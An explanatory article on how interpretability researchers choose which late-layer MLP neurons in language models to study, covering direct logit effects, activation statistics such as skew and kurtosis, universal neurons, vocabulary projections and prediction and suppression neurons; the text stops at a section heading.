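# How researchers choose which late-layer neurons to study in large language models

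## Neurons, late layers and the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, often study these neurons one at a time. They are particularly interested in neurons near the output because their effect on the next token is the easiest to calculate. There are far too many neurons for a person to examine, so researchers must either choose some or have another model examine them. Which neurons they choose affects what they can conclude about neurons in general.

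### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that recurs throughout this literature, the list has 4,096 entries. In each layer, the attention part then moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP.

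Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that some neurons do this. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can split its final state into terms, one for each neuron, and ask how each term affects the prediction.

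Researchers have not agreed on which layers count as "late". *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) concentrates on the final layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) uses the last four of 24 layers for one analysis and the last two for another. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes six neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, all from the last four layers. Papers usually name a neuron by layer and position, counting layers from zero, so 31.9634 is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B.

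### What a neuron computes

In older models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, a neuron has one set of input weights *r*, a constant *b* and one set of output weights *w*. Its activation is a single number at each token position:

a = σ(r · x + b)

Here *x* is the residual stream after a normalisation step, and *r · x* is the dot product, which is large when *x* points in the direction of *r*. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream. So the input weights determine when a neuron activates, and the output weights determine what it adds. GPT-2's version of σ, the GELU, never falls below about −0.17, so a plain neuron can add a large positive multiple of *w* but only a small negative one.

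Current models mostly use gated neurons. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first model of that name, describes the switch to one such design, SwiGLU. A gated neuron reads the residual stream twice, with gate weights *g* and linear input weights *r*, and multiplies the results:

a = Swish(g · x) × (r · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish (also known as SiLU) resembles GELU in that it is close to *z* for large positive *z* and close to zero for very negative *z*. Suppose *g · x* is 4 and *r · x* is 5. Swish(4) is about 3.93, and multiplying by 5 gives an activation of about 20. If *r · x* is −5 instead, the activation is about −20, and the neuron subtracts 20 times its output weights from the residual stream instead of adding them. If *g · x* is −4 and *r · x* is 5, Swish(−4) is about −0.07 and the activation is only about −0.36.

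This makes the sign of an activation matter in a way it hardly did for GPT-2. The two signs, or poles, can go with different contexts. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected separate passages for each pole of every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron's most negative activations came in passages about places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive in passages that mention the east coast or the Eastern Sierra. But which pole is positive is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both *r* and *w* leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged.

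A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual argument for studying neurons anyway is that σ, or the gate, acts on each one separately, which makes them distinct units in the model's arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues note that the coordinates of the residual stream lack this status, because one could rotate them all, adjust the weights to match, and get the same model. There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that could reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about a hundred times smaller with neuron activations than with the coordinates of the MLP's output.

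### From an activation to a probability

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities in three steps.

1. The final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size, the scale *s*. In Llama models *s* is the root mean square of the entries. GPT-2 subtracts the average entry first and then divides by the standard deviation. Both also multiply each entry by a learned constant, which analysts usually fold into the next step.
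2. The unembedding matrix holds one vector *u* for each token in the vocabulary, which in Llama 3.1 8B means 128,256 vectors, according to the model table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The dot product of *u* with the normalised stream is that token's score, its logit.
3. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one.

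Now take one neuron in the last layer. The final residual stream is everything else plus *a* × *w*, and a token's logit is therefore

logit = u · (everything else) / s + a × (w · u) / s

The last term is the neuron's direct logit effect on that token. It equals the activation times the alignment between the neuron's output weights and the token's unembedding vector, divided by the scale. With an activation of 20, an alignment of 0.5 and a scale of 5, the neuron adds 20 × 0.5 / 5 = 2 to the logit.

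Under the softmax, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any token whose logit stays the same by e², or about 7.4. The change in probability depends on the token's starting probability. If no other logit changes, a token at 10 percent rises to about 45 percent, while one at 0.1 percent rises to 0.7 percent. An activation of −20 would subtract 2 from the logit and divide the odds by 7.4.

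Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the next-token probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how layers compensate for one another, therefore subtracts the average logit before taking any measurements.

Researchers also use a version that leaves out the activation. Gurnee and colleagues multiply the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output weights, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary without running the model. These numbers show which tokens the neuron would promote if it activated positively, but not when or how strongly it activates. For a gated neuron, a negative activation reverses the ranking of tokens.

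### How far back the shortcut works

The formula treats *s* as a constant, but strictly *s* depends on the neuron's own output, which is part of the vector whose size *s* measures. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in models, presents the additive formula as a theorem with no interaction between neurons, but its derivation omits the final normalisation. *The Hydra Effect* fixes *s* at the value it took when the model ran, which makes the sum exact.

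For most last-layer neurons, the omission matters little. A stream with 4,096 entries and a scale *s* of 5 has a length of 5 × 64 = 320. If a neuron has an activation of 20 and output weights of length 1, and its output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the length grows to about 320.6 and *s* rises by 0.2 percent. If the output weights were ten times as long, *s* would rise by 18 percent and every other contribution to the logits would shrink by the same factor.

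Stolfo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's prediction error, once letting the scale *s* change in response and once holding it fixed. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they differed greatly for six entropy neurons, which mainly alter how spread out the prediction is. So for a typical neuron in the last layer, the direct logit effect is nearly the entire effect, and the known exceptions affect the prediction through *s*.

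When a neuron is in an earlier layer, the layers after it take its output as part of their input, and their own outputs change as a result. The direct logit effect does not include these changes.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how GPT-2 completes a year so that it falls later than a year already given. For neurons in the second-to-last MLP, the paper compares the unembedding calculation with an experiment that alters a neuron's contribution only along its direct path to the output. The results were much the same, differing only in magnitude. This supports using the calculation to measure a neuron's direct effect on the output, but it doesn't show how much those neurons also affected the output through the final layer.

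The indirect part can be large enough that ignoring it is misleading. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small transformers into readable programs, describes an MLP whose output reaches the prediction through a later attention head. The correct reading multiplies the MLP's output by that head's weights and then by the unembedding. Applying the unembedding directly picks up a side effect and produces what the paper calls an "illusory" interpretation. Some components matter only because they change which earlier tokens a later head attends to, and the unembedding calculation misses that role. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, warns that indirect effects can even cancel or reverse direct ones.

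Layers seem to routinely cancel some of what the previous layer wrote. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) measures this damping. In every gated model in the study, most or all of it came from neurons that would strengthen the damped direction if their gates were open. A closed gate still lets through a small value of the opposite sign (−0.07 in the example above), and these values add up across thousands of neurons. In GPT-2 and other models without gates, the damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

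There is also no neutral way to count a neuron's indirect effect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores neurons in Pythia-1b, a small open model, with all paths through other MLPs blocked. This gives too little weight to neurons that depend on later MLPs, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If those paths are open, however, an early neuron and the later one that passes its effect along can both receive credit for the same effect. The direct logit effect is best read as nearly the whole effect for neurons in the last layer, and as a first guess that needs checking for neurons in earlier layers.

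### Choosing neurons and choosing passages

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly four years of full-time work. The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) imply about 2.3 million neurons for the 70B model and 6.7 million for the 405B. A study limited to the last layer of the 8B model would still have 14,336 neurons to choose from.

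Besides choosing neurons, researchers must choose which passages to show for each one, because a neuron has an activation at every token of every text, which is too many to inspect. They commonly run the model over a large body of text and keep the top-activating examples, the passages where the neuron's activation peaks highest. For gated neurons, they often also keep the passages with the most negative activations.

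Choosing which neurons to study and choosing which of their activations to examine are independent decisions, and either can distort the result. For most of their six case studies, Gerstner and Schütze chose the neuron whose output weights most sharply favoured or opposed a small set of tokens, then examined its strongest positive and negative activations in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. They acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking, since they picked neurons they expected to be interpretable. Choi and colleagues avoided that problem by describing every neuron, but they still showed the describing model only the passages with each neuron's most extreme activations. They report that neurons with high estimated influence on a behaviour sometimes have activations well below that range, so the description may not cover what the neuron was doing in those cases.

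Researchers choose neurons in four main ways. The simplest is to take those that activate most strongly on the text of interest. The second is to ignore the text and look for neurons whose output weights affect a recognisable set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to identify "prediction" neurons, which raise the logits of such a set, and "suppression" neurons, which lower them. The third, used by Arora and colleagues, is to rank neurons by an estimate of how much each contributed to a particular output and keep the highest. The fourth is to draw neurons at random or cover all of them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) covered all the neurons in GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write the explanations.

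## Choosing the neurons that activate most strongly

Ranking neurons by activation takes the least computation of any selection method because it needs only the forward pass, which the model performs anyway to predict a token. A researcher runs the model on some text, records each neuron's activation at each token, summarizes each neuron's activations as a single score and keeps the neurons with the highest scores. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied models of up to 66 billion parameters on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time.

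The method also requires no prior idea of what a neuron does. Ranking neurons by their effect on an output requires choosing the output first, and a search for neurons that promote related tokens will find only neurons of that kind. An activation ranking can find a neuron that nobody thought to look for. If the neuron stays near zero on almost all text and jumps to a high value on one token in ten thousand, those few tokens probably share something, and a person who reads them has a fair chance of finding out what.

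There is some evidence that people can find patterns in the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, drew 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model, ten per layer, and gave graduate students the 25 passages on which each neuron activated most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and between 65 and 80 percent of the passages fitted a pattern. The standard was lenient, since a pattern had to occur in only three of the 25 passages and a single student judged each neuron. The experiment also did not test whether a neuron that activates strongly has a strong effect on the model's prediction.

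### What each statistic measures

A neuron has one activation per token, so ranking neurons requires summarizing each neuron's activations as a single number. The table shows eight common statistics for three invented neurons, each with 10,000 activations. The spike neuron activates at 20 on ten tokens and at zero on the rest. The steady neuron activates at 2 on half the tokens and at 4 on the other half. The two-sided neuron, which could exist only in a gated model, activates at 5 on half the tokens and at −5 on the other half. "Deviation" means an activation minus the neuron's own mean, and SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

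| Statistic | Definition | Spike | Steady | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest activation | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | average activation | 0.02 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | average activation, ignoring signs | 0.02 | 3 | 5 |
| 99th percentile | value that 99% of activations do not exceed | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Firing frequency | share of tokens with activation above zero | 0.1% | 100% | 50% |
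| Variance | average squared deviation | 0.4 | 1 | 25 |
| Skew | average cubed deviation, divided by SD³ | 31.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | average fourth power of the deviation, divided by SD⁴ | 998 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three neurons ranks first on some of these measures. The maximum, the skew and the kurtosis rank the spike neuron first, the kind with a specific trigger. But a single odd token in the dataset can determine the maximum. A high quantile avoids this problem, but it must be high enough to capture the spikes. The 99th percentile ranks the spike neuron last because that neuron fires on fewer than one token in a hundred, whereas the 99.95th percentile would give it a score of 20.

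The mean and the firing frequency both select the steady neuron, which is probably the least interesting of the three because it outputs much the same thing whatever the text. Real units can also have a constant component. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plotted activations in the attention part of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and found that most units centre on zero, but a minority centre elsewhere or have more than one peak. These units are not MLP neurons, but in MLP neurons too, a high mean absolute value can come from a large constant. Subtracting each neuron's typical value removes that constant.

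Skew and kurtosis don't depend on the overall scale of a neuron's activations. If every activation were 1,000 times smaller, so that the neuron peaked at 0.02 instead of 20, both values would stay the same, so it makes sense to also check the size of the peak. For comparison, a bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Researchers often transform these scores before ranking. To standardise a score within a layer, they subtract the layer's average score and divide by the standard deviation of that layer's scores. This changes comparisons between layers but not the order within a layer.

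Researchers may also take the difference between a neuron's mean activation on two sets of text, such as French and English. A steady neuron with a mean of 3 on both sets would score zero. The subtraction cancels the effect of anything the sets have in common, but differences other than language still affect the score. If the French texts are news and the English texts are computer code, some of the top neurons will respond to code.

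Statistics that depend on the size of activations are also sensitive to how a neuron's weights are scaled. Doubling a gated neuron's linear input weights and halving its output weights doubles every activation, but the neuron still adds the same vector to the residual stream. Two models that behave identically could therefore give different rankings by maximum, mean or variance, even within one layer. The problem is smaller in practice because training usually penalises large weights, which discourages imbalances between the input and output weights. Researchers can avoid the problem by using firing frequency, skew or kurtosis, which don't change under this rescaling, or by multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output weight vector.

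### Choices that change the ranking

Two researchers who both rank neurons by maximum activation can still get very different lists. One common reason is whether they count the first token of the sequence, which is often a special marker that carries no content. Voita and colleagues left it out when they searched for neurons that detect particular tokens, because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also excluded it, along with padding and line breaks, when they compared neurons between models. They found 105 neurons that activate for the first token, and most of the largest-weight neurons they looked at were of this type. Suppose a neuron reaches 100 on the first token of every 512-token passage and stays at zero otherwise. Its maximum is 100, which may put it at the top of the list, but its mean is about 0.2, and both are zero if the first token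 is excluded.

Researchers who record activations only at the last token of each prompt will get a different ranking from those who record them at every token. In Meta's OPT models, Voita and colleagues found neurons whose firing depends largely on a token's position in the text, including some that fire only at the first few positions. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons concentrated in the first three layers of GPT-2, so they are less of a concern in late layers.

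The amount of text before the token is especially important for late neurons. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) removed the preceding text bit by bit and found that neurons in later layers need a much longer context to activate than neurons in early ones. Short excerpts will therefore understate how strongly late neurons activate compared with early ones.

The dataset limits which neurons a ranking can find. If a neuron fires on one token in a million, a sample of 100,000 tokens will miss it about nine times in ten, and the neuron will score the same as one that never fires. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a method that uses the weights of GPT-2 Small and a single sample text to find first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of the preceding text. Some of the neurons it found never activated on the sample text, so an activation ranking on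 that text would have missed them. The method is specific to the first layer, but a late-layer neuron can just as easily be silent on a given sample.

The sign of a neuron's activations matters mainly in gated models, where either end of the neuron's range could equally have been the positive one. A ranking by largest positive activation will include a neuron with a rare peak of 20 but leave out its mirror image, which has a rare trough of −20. Ranking by absolute value or kurtosis treats the two neurons the same, while their skews have opposite signs.

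"Firing" is also hard to define in a gated model. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which sets every negative input to zero, so a neuron either fires or doesn't. A gated neuron almost never outputs exactly zero. If its gate input is −4 and its linear input is −5, the gate is nearly closed, but the activation is about +0.36, so a count of positive activations includes it. If the gate input is 4 and the linear input is −5, the gate is open, but the activation is about −20, so the count excludes it. Counting neurons with open gates instead would avoid both errors.

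In plain neurons, skew and kurtosis depend on whether one measures before or after the activation function. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve centred on zero, its skew is 0 and its kurtosis is 3. After ReLU cuts off the negative half, the skew is about 1.6 and the kurtosis about 5.4. The neuron would look mildly selective to anyone who had only the output, even though it has no special trigger. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the values before the activation function.

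They also reported each statistic as a percentile among the neurons of the same layer, so that they could compare layers and models. The layers with the largest activations can dominate a single ranking across the whole model. Percentiles prevent that, but they also mean that the same proportion of neurons in every layer ranks at the top, even in a layer where no neuron stands out.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

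The best evidence that the shape of a neuron's activations is meaningful comes from comparing separately trained models. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through five versions of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in every version.

For each neuron in one version of the model, the researchers computed the correlation of its activations with those of every neuron in each of the other four versions, kept the highest correlation from each version, and averaged the four. Because some correlation arises by chance among so many candidates, they repeated the calculation with random mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons, and subtracted the result. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged had no principled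 basis. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed.

Before the activation function, the universal neurons' values had very high skew and kurtosis. They were usually negative, so the neurons seldom fired, but occasionally they were strongly positive. Other neurons typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a bell curve. The researchers could usually tell what a universal neuron responded to by inspecting it by hand. One would expect this if a rare, high peak indicates a specific trigger that the model has a reason to learn every time it is trained.

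The result supports ranking by skew or kurtosis, but less strongly than it may seem. It shows that most universal neurons are heavily skewed, but someone who uses the ranking needs to know how many heavily skewed neurons are universal. If even 5 percent of the model's 97,051 non-universal neurons were as skewed, they would outnumber the universal ones by nearly four to one. A neuron that does not recur may still be worth studying, but the evidence from recurrence doesn't apply to it.

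The models were also small, and the share of universal neurons varied between them. It was 4.16 percent in GPT2-small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have a smaller share. But these two models have the same number of layers and neurons, so size can't explain the difference between them.

### Dead neurons and rare firing

Many of the neurons that respond to the most specific inputs are far from the output. The most common type of universal neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found activates for one particular word or part of a word and appears mainly in the first two layers.

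Voita and colleagues found a similar divide in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it never fired on a varied collection of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of neurons were dead. All the layers with many dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the remaining neurons in those layers also fired least often. In the second half, almost every neuron fired on at least one token.

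A dead neuron in this sense could still fire on text outside the sample. If tokens were independent draws, we could say with 95 percent confidence that a neuron that never fired on 20 million of them fires on fewer than about one in 7 million tokens. But tokens in real text come in related groups, so a neuron for some rare subject might fire often on documents that the sample did not include.

Voita and colleagues proposed an explanation for the divide but did not test it directly. They suggested that early layers handle simple patterns, such as individual words, which are few enough for each to have its own neuron. Later layers would handle finer distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous for that, so each neuron would have to help represent many of them. The 350-million-parameter model does not fit the pattern, as it has no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies normalisation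 after each attention and MLP block rather than before.

Firing frequency is therefore of limited use for choosing late-layer neurons, at least in models like OPT. Late layers have hardly any dead neurons to discard, and many neurons are active on a typical text. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. OPT dates from 2022, and its percentages do not carry over to gated models, which have no direct equivalent of its exact zeros.

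### Neurons specific to one language

Comparing activations between sets of text can produce a more useful selection. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) searched Llama 3.1 8B and three other current models for neurons that fire mainly in one language. It used an existing method, Language Activation Probability Entropy, which extends the comparison from two sets of text to any number.

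For each neuron, they measured how often it fires on text in each of 21 languages and divided those rates by their total, so that they sum to one. They then computed the entropy of the resulting shares *p*:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

A neuron that fires equally often in all 21 languages has an entropy of ln 21, or about 3.04. One that fires equally often in two languages and never in the rest has an entropy of 0.69, and one that fires in only one language has an entropy of 0. The researchers removed neurons that did not fire often in any language, then kept those with the lowest entropy, between 1 and 5 percent of the total. Without the first step, a neuron that fired only once, on a French token, would have an entropy of 0 and be counted as specific to French.

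In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the selected neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of the 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28, and relatively few were in layers 0 to 15. Related languages shared many neurons. Swedish and Danish, for example, had 290 in common, about three quarters of the total for each. Earlier studies of other models, such as Llama 2 and BLOOM, had found language-specific neurons in both early and late layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found them concentrated in later layers in all the models they tested, which suggests that newer models differ from older ones, although they also used a different set of languages from the earlier studies.

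The filter may also have influenced which layers the neurons came from. A neuron passed only if its activation rate exceeded the 95th percentile of all activation rates in at least one language. If that threshold is the same for every layer, layers whose neurons fire more often will have more candidates. Computing the percentile separately for each layer would show how much of the late peak remains.

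The researchers also changed the activations of the selected neurons while asking the models six simple questions in each language. They set the neurons for that language to zero or slightly below and added the average activation of another language's neurons. With 5 percent of neurons selected, Llama 3.1 8B answered in the intended language 55 percent of the time. The neurons therefore affect the output language as a group, but the test does not show what each one contributes.

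### Reading a late neuron by the token that follows

After selecting a neuron from a ranking, researchers usually work out what it does from its top-activating examples. They tend to look at the token where the activation peaks and the text before it. This works for an early neuron that detects a word, but the examples for a late neuron may have only the text after the peak in common.

The model uses its final state at each token to predict the next one. No attention layer comes after a last-layer neuron to carry its output to other positions, so when the neuron activates at a token, it can only affect the prediction of the next token. If the neuron helps predict "line", its top examples are places where "line" is likely to come next. Geva and colleagues cite a sentence about a voyage in 1805 that mentions "one ship of the". Passages about a queue, a railway and an actor's part could appear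 beside it, and they would look unrelated if the display stopped at the token where the neuron activates most strongly, without showing the "line" that follows.

For that neuron, 84 percent of the top 50 passages continued with "line", the token its output weights favoured most. In the upper layers generally, the annotators found passages with similar contexts but no clear similarities in wording. Deleting a passage's last token also reduced the activation less in those layers than in lower ones, which is consistent with the neurons responding to more than the current word.

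However, the favoured token rarely matches the next token exactly. Geva and colleagues compared the token each neuron's output weights favour most with the token that follows its single strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11, but only to 3.5 percent of neurons. That is still far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance with a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, so the connection is real. The test is also strict, because it counts a neuron that favours "line" as a failure if its top example continues with "lines", and it misses any neuron that favours a group of tokens about equally.

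The continuations may share a type of phrase instead of a particular token. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, gives its automatic explainer a list of the tokens after each peak. In one example, which concerns a learned combination of activations instead of a single neuron, the peaks were on the seemingly unrelated tokens "Brief", "Bad", "Met" and "Silence". The tokens that followed were "History", "and", "Your" and "of", which together show that each peak falls partway through the title of a well-known book, film or television series.

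Automatic explanations have worked less well for late neurons, and leaving out the next token might be one reason. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its explanations were poor for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. It also tried explanations based on the next token.

It also helps to show the model's most likely predictions, since a neuron can respond to a likely next token that doesn't appear in the text. Even when the same kind of token follows every top example, the examples don't show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses it. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that lower the logits of years activate far more often when the next token is a year. They suspected that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. In a list of top examples, such a neuron would look just like one that promotes years. Researchers have to check the sign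 of the activation and the neuron's output weights to tell the two apart.

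## Choosing neurons by the tokens they promote or suppress

Researchers can also choose neurons without running the model on any text. They multiply a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to get the token scores described earlier, which are known as the neuron's vocabulary projection. They can then look for neurons whose scores stand out for a recognisable set of tokens, such as years. The scores show how those neurons can affect the model's prediction.

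The method has advantages over ranking by activation. It doesn't depend on a dataset, so it can find neurons that fire too rarely to show up in a sample of text. It also takes little compute. Gerstner and Schütze needed less than a minute on one GPU to compare the input and output weights of every neuron in a model, but about 25 hours to find each neuron's strongest activations in 20 million tokens. Vocabulary projection takes more arithmetic than their weight comparison, but it also needs only the weights. The projection also concerns a neuron's effect, whereas top-activating examples show what triggers the neuron.

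### Evidence that output weights are readable

In their 2020 study of a 16-layer model, Geva and colleagues turned each neuron's token scores into probabilities with a softmax and picked the 100 neurons whose top token had the highest probability. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token came next in at least one of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most strongly. It came next in 92 percent of passages for a neuron whose top token was "part", but only 16 percent for one whose top token was "played" and 4 percent for one whose top token was "jail".

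In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can make sense of the token scores. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer of GPT-2 Small and of the same 16-layer model. Graduate students looked for patterns among each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

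In GPT-2, 37 percent of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16 percent for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the other model, the figures were 55 and 23 percent. The comparison with random vectors is important because people can find patterns in almost any list of 30 words. The results also describe typical neurons, since nobody selected the neurons for being readable. Most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern, although Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns because they had to judge rare words and word fragments without context.

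Geva and colleagues then asked whether MLPs mainly raise good candidates or lower bad ones. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten neurons in each layer with the largest contributions, measured as the size of the activation times the length of the output weights. When an MLP moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, these neurons gave that token an average score of 1.3, with extremes of 8.5 and −4.9. When a token lost first place, its average score was still positive, at 0.1, which suggests that other tokens overtook it rather than that the strongest neurons pushed it down. They concluded that MLPs build predictions mainly by promoting tokens.

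They also tested the idea by strengthening ten neurons in GPT-2, which they chose for what their output weights promote. This made the model's text almost 50 percent less toxic.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Reading 30 tokens took the annotators 8.5 minutes per neuron, which is too slow for a whole model. Gurnee and colleagues automated the search by looking at the shape of each neuron's scores:

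1. Subtract from the unembedding whatever all tokens share, since the softmax ignores it. The scores then average zero.
2. Compare the neuron's output weights with each token's unembedding vector. The dot product gives the effect on the logit per unit of activation. To compare neurons across layers, use the cosine instead, which ignores the lengths of both vectors.
3. Compute the variance, skew and kurtosis of the scores. These are the same statistics as for activations, but taken over the tokens of the vocabulary instead of the tokens of a text.

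A prediction neuron gives a few tokens much higher scores than the rest, so its scores have high kurtosis and positive skew. A suppression neuron also has high kurtosis, but its skew is negative because the few outlying tokens score low. A partition neuron splits most of the vocabulary into two groups, promoting one and suppressing the other, so its scores have high variance.

The table shows invented versions of three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Every score also includes random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The last row contains only this noise.

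| Neuron | Effect per unit of activation | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | raises 300 year tokens by 1 | 0.0085 | 7.6 | 83 |
| Suppression | lowers 100 tokens containing "(" by 1 | 0.0045 | −6.6 | 101 |
| Partition | raises the 25,000 tokens that begin with a space by 0.3, lowers the rest by 0.3 | 0.0925 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Unselective | background only | 0.0025 | 0 | 3 |

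In GPT-2, a token that starts a new word usually includes the space before it, so the partition neuron shifts the odds between starting a new word and continuing the current one. A search for high kurtosis would miss this neuron because its kurtosis is even lower than the unselective neuron's. Searches using any of the three statistics would also miss neurons that have almost no effect on any particular token, some of which adjust the model's confidence instead.

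Researchers choose the cutoff for "high" kurtosis, and their choice affects what kind of neuron passes. Gurnee and colleagues used 10 when they examined the skew of late neurons. Gerstner and Schütze used about 234 for OLMo-7B, so that no neuron would count as both a partition neuron and one of the other two types. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that affects more than about 210 tokens equally cannot reach 234, even if it has no effect on the rest. The year neuron in the table would fail this cutoff. A cutoff that high favours neurons for the various spellings of a single word, and the six neurons in Gerstner and Schütze's case studies concern "review", "well", "again", "these", "when" and "there".

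### Suppression takes over at the end

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in five separately trained copies of GPT2-medium. Prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle of the model. Just before the output, the balance suddenly shifted to a much larger number of suppression neurons. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, which could have produced the pattern artificially. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which use separate matrices and have 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same result.

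Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families. Prediction neurons peaked about 85 percent of the way through the layers, or around layer 27 in a 32-layer model, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. In the Phi models, nearly 15 percent of neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25 percent were suppression neurons, at least five times the density in GPT-2.

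Lad and colleagues also applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. This intermediate prediction began to approach the final one quickly at about the depth where prediction neurons appear. They propose that models first assemble candidates for the next token and then, in the last layers, remove what is no longer needed. The matching depth is consistent with this proposal, but it doesn't show that prediction neurons cause the change, because everything else in those layers contributes too.

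As described earlier, the neurons that suppress years fire most when the next token is a year, which seems backwards. Lad and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL for words ending in "-ing". They trained simple classifiers to predict from a single neuron's activation whether the next token would be "ing". The best classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself.

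This makes sense if many neurons change the logits of the same tokens. Suppose prediction neurons add 3 to the logits of years and suppression neurons subtract 1. The logits still rise by 2, so the suppression neurons have only made the increase smaller. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons of both types for the same sets of tokens. They suggested that if each neuron makes partly independent errors, the sum is a better-calibrated estimate than any single neuron's. They did not test this hypothesis by removing neurons.

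Gurnee and colleagues also revised the 2022 claim by Geva and colleagues, concluding that late MLPs build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons by their weights alone. Geva and colleagues measured the largest contributions on actual text, and none of their cases of a token rising to first place came from the last layer, where suppression neurons are most common. A layer could have more suppression neurons than prediction neurons and still promote tokens more than it suppresses them, if its prediction neurons activate more strongly.

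### Gated neurons and the problem of sign

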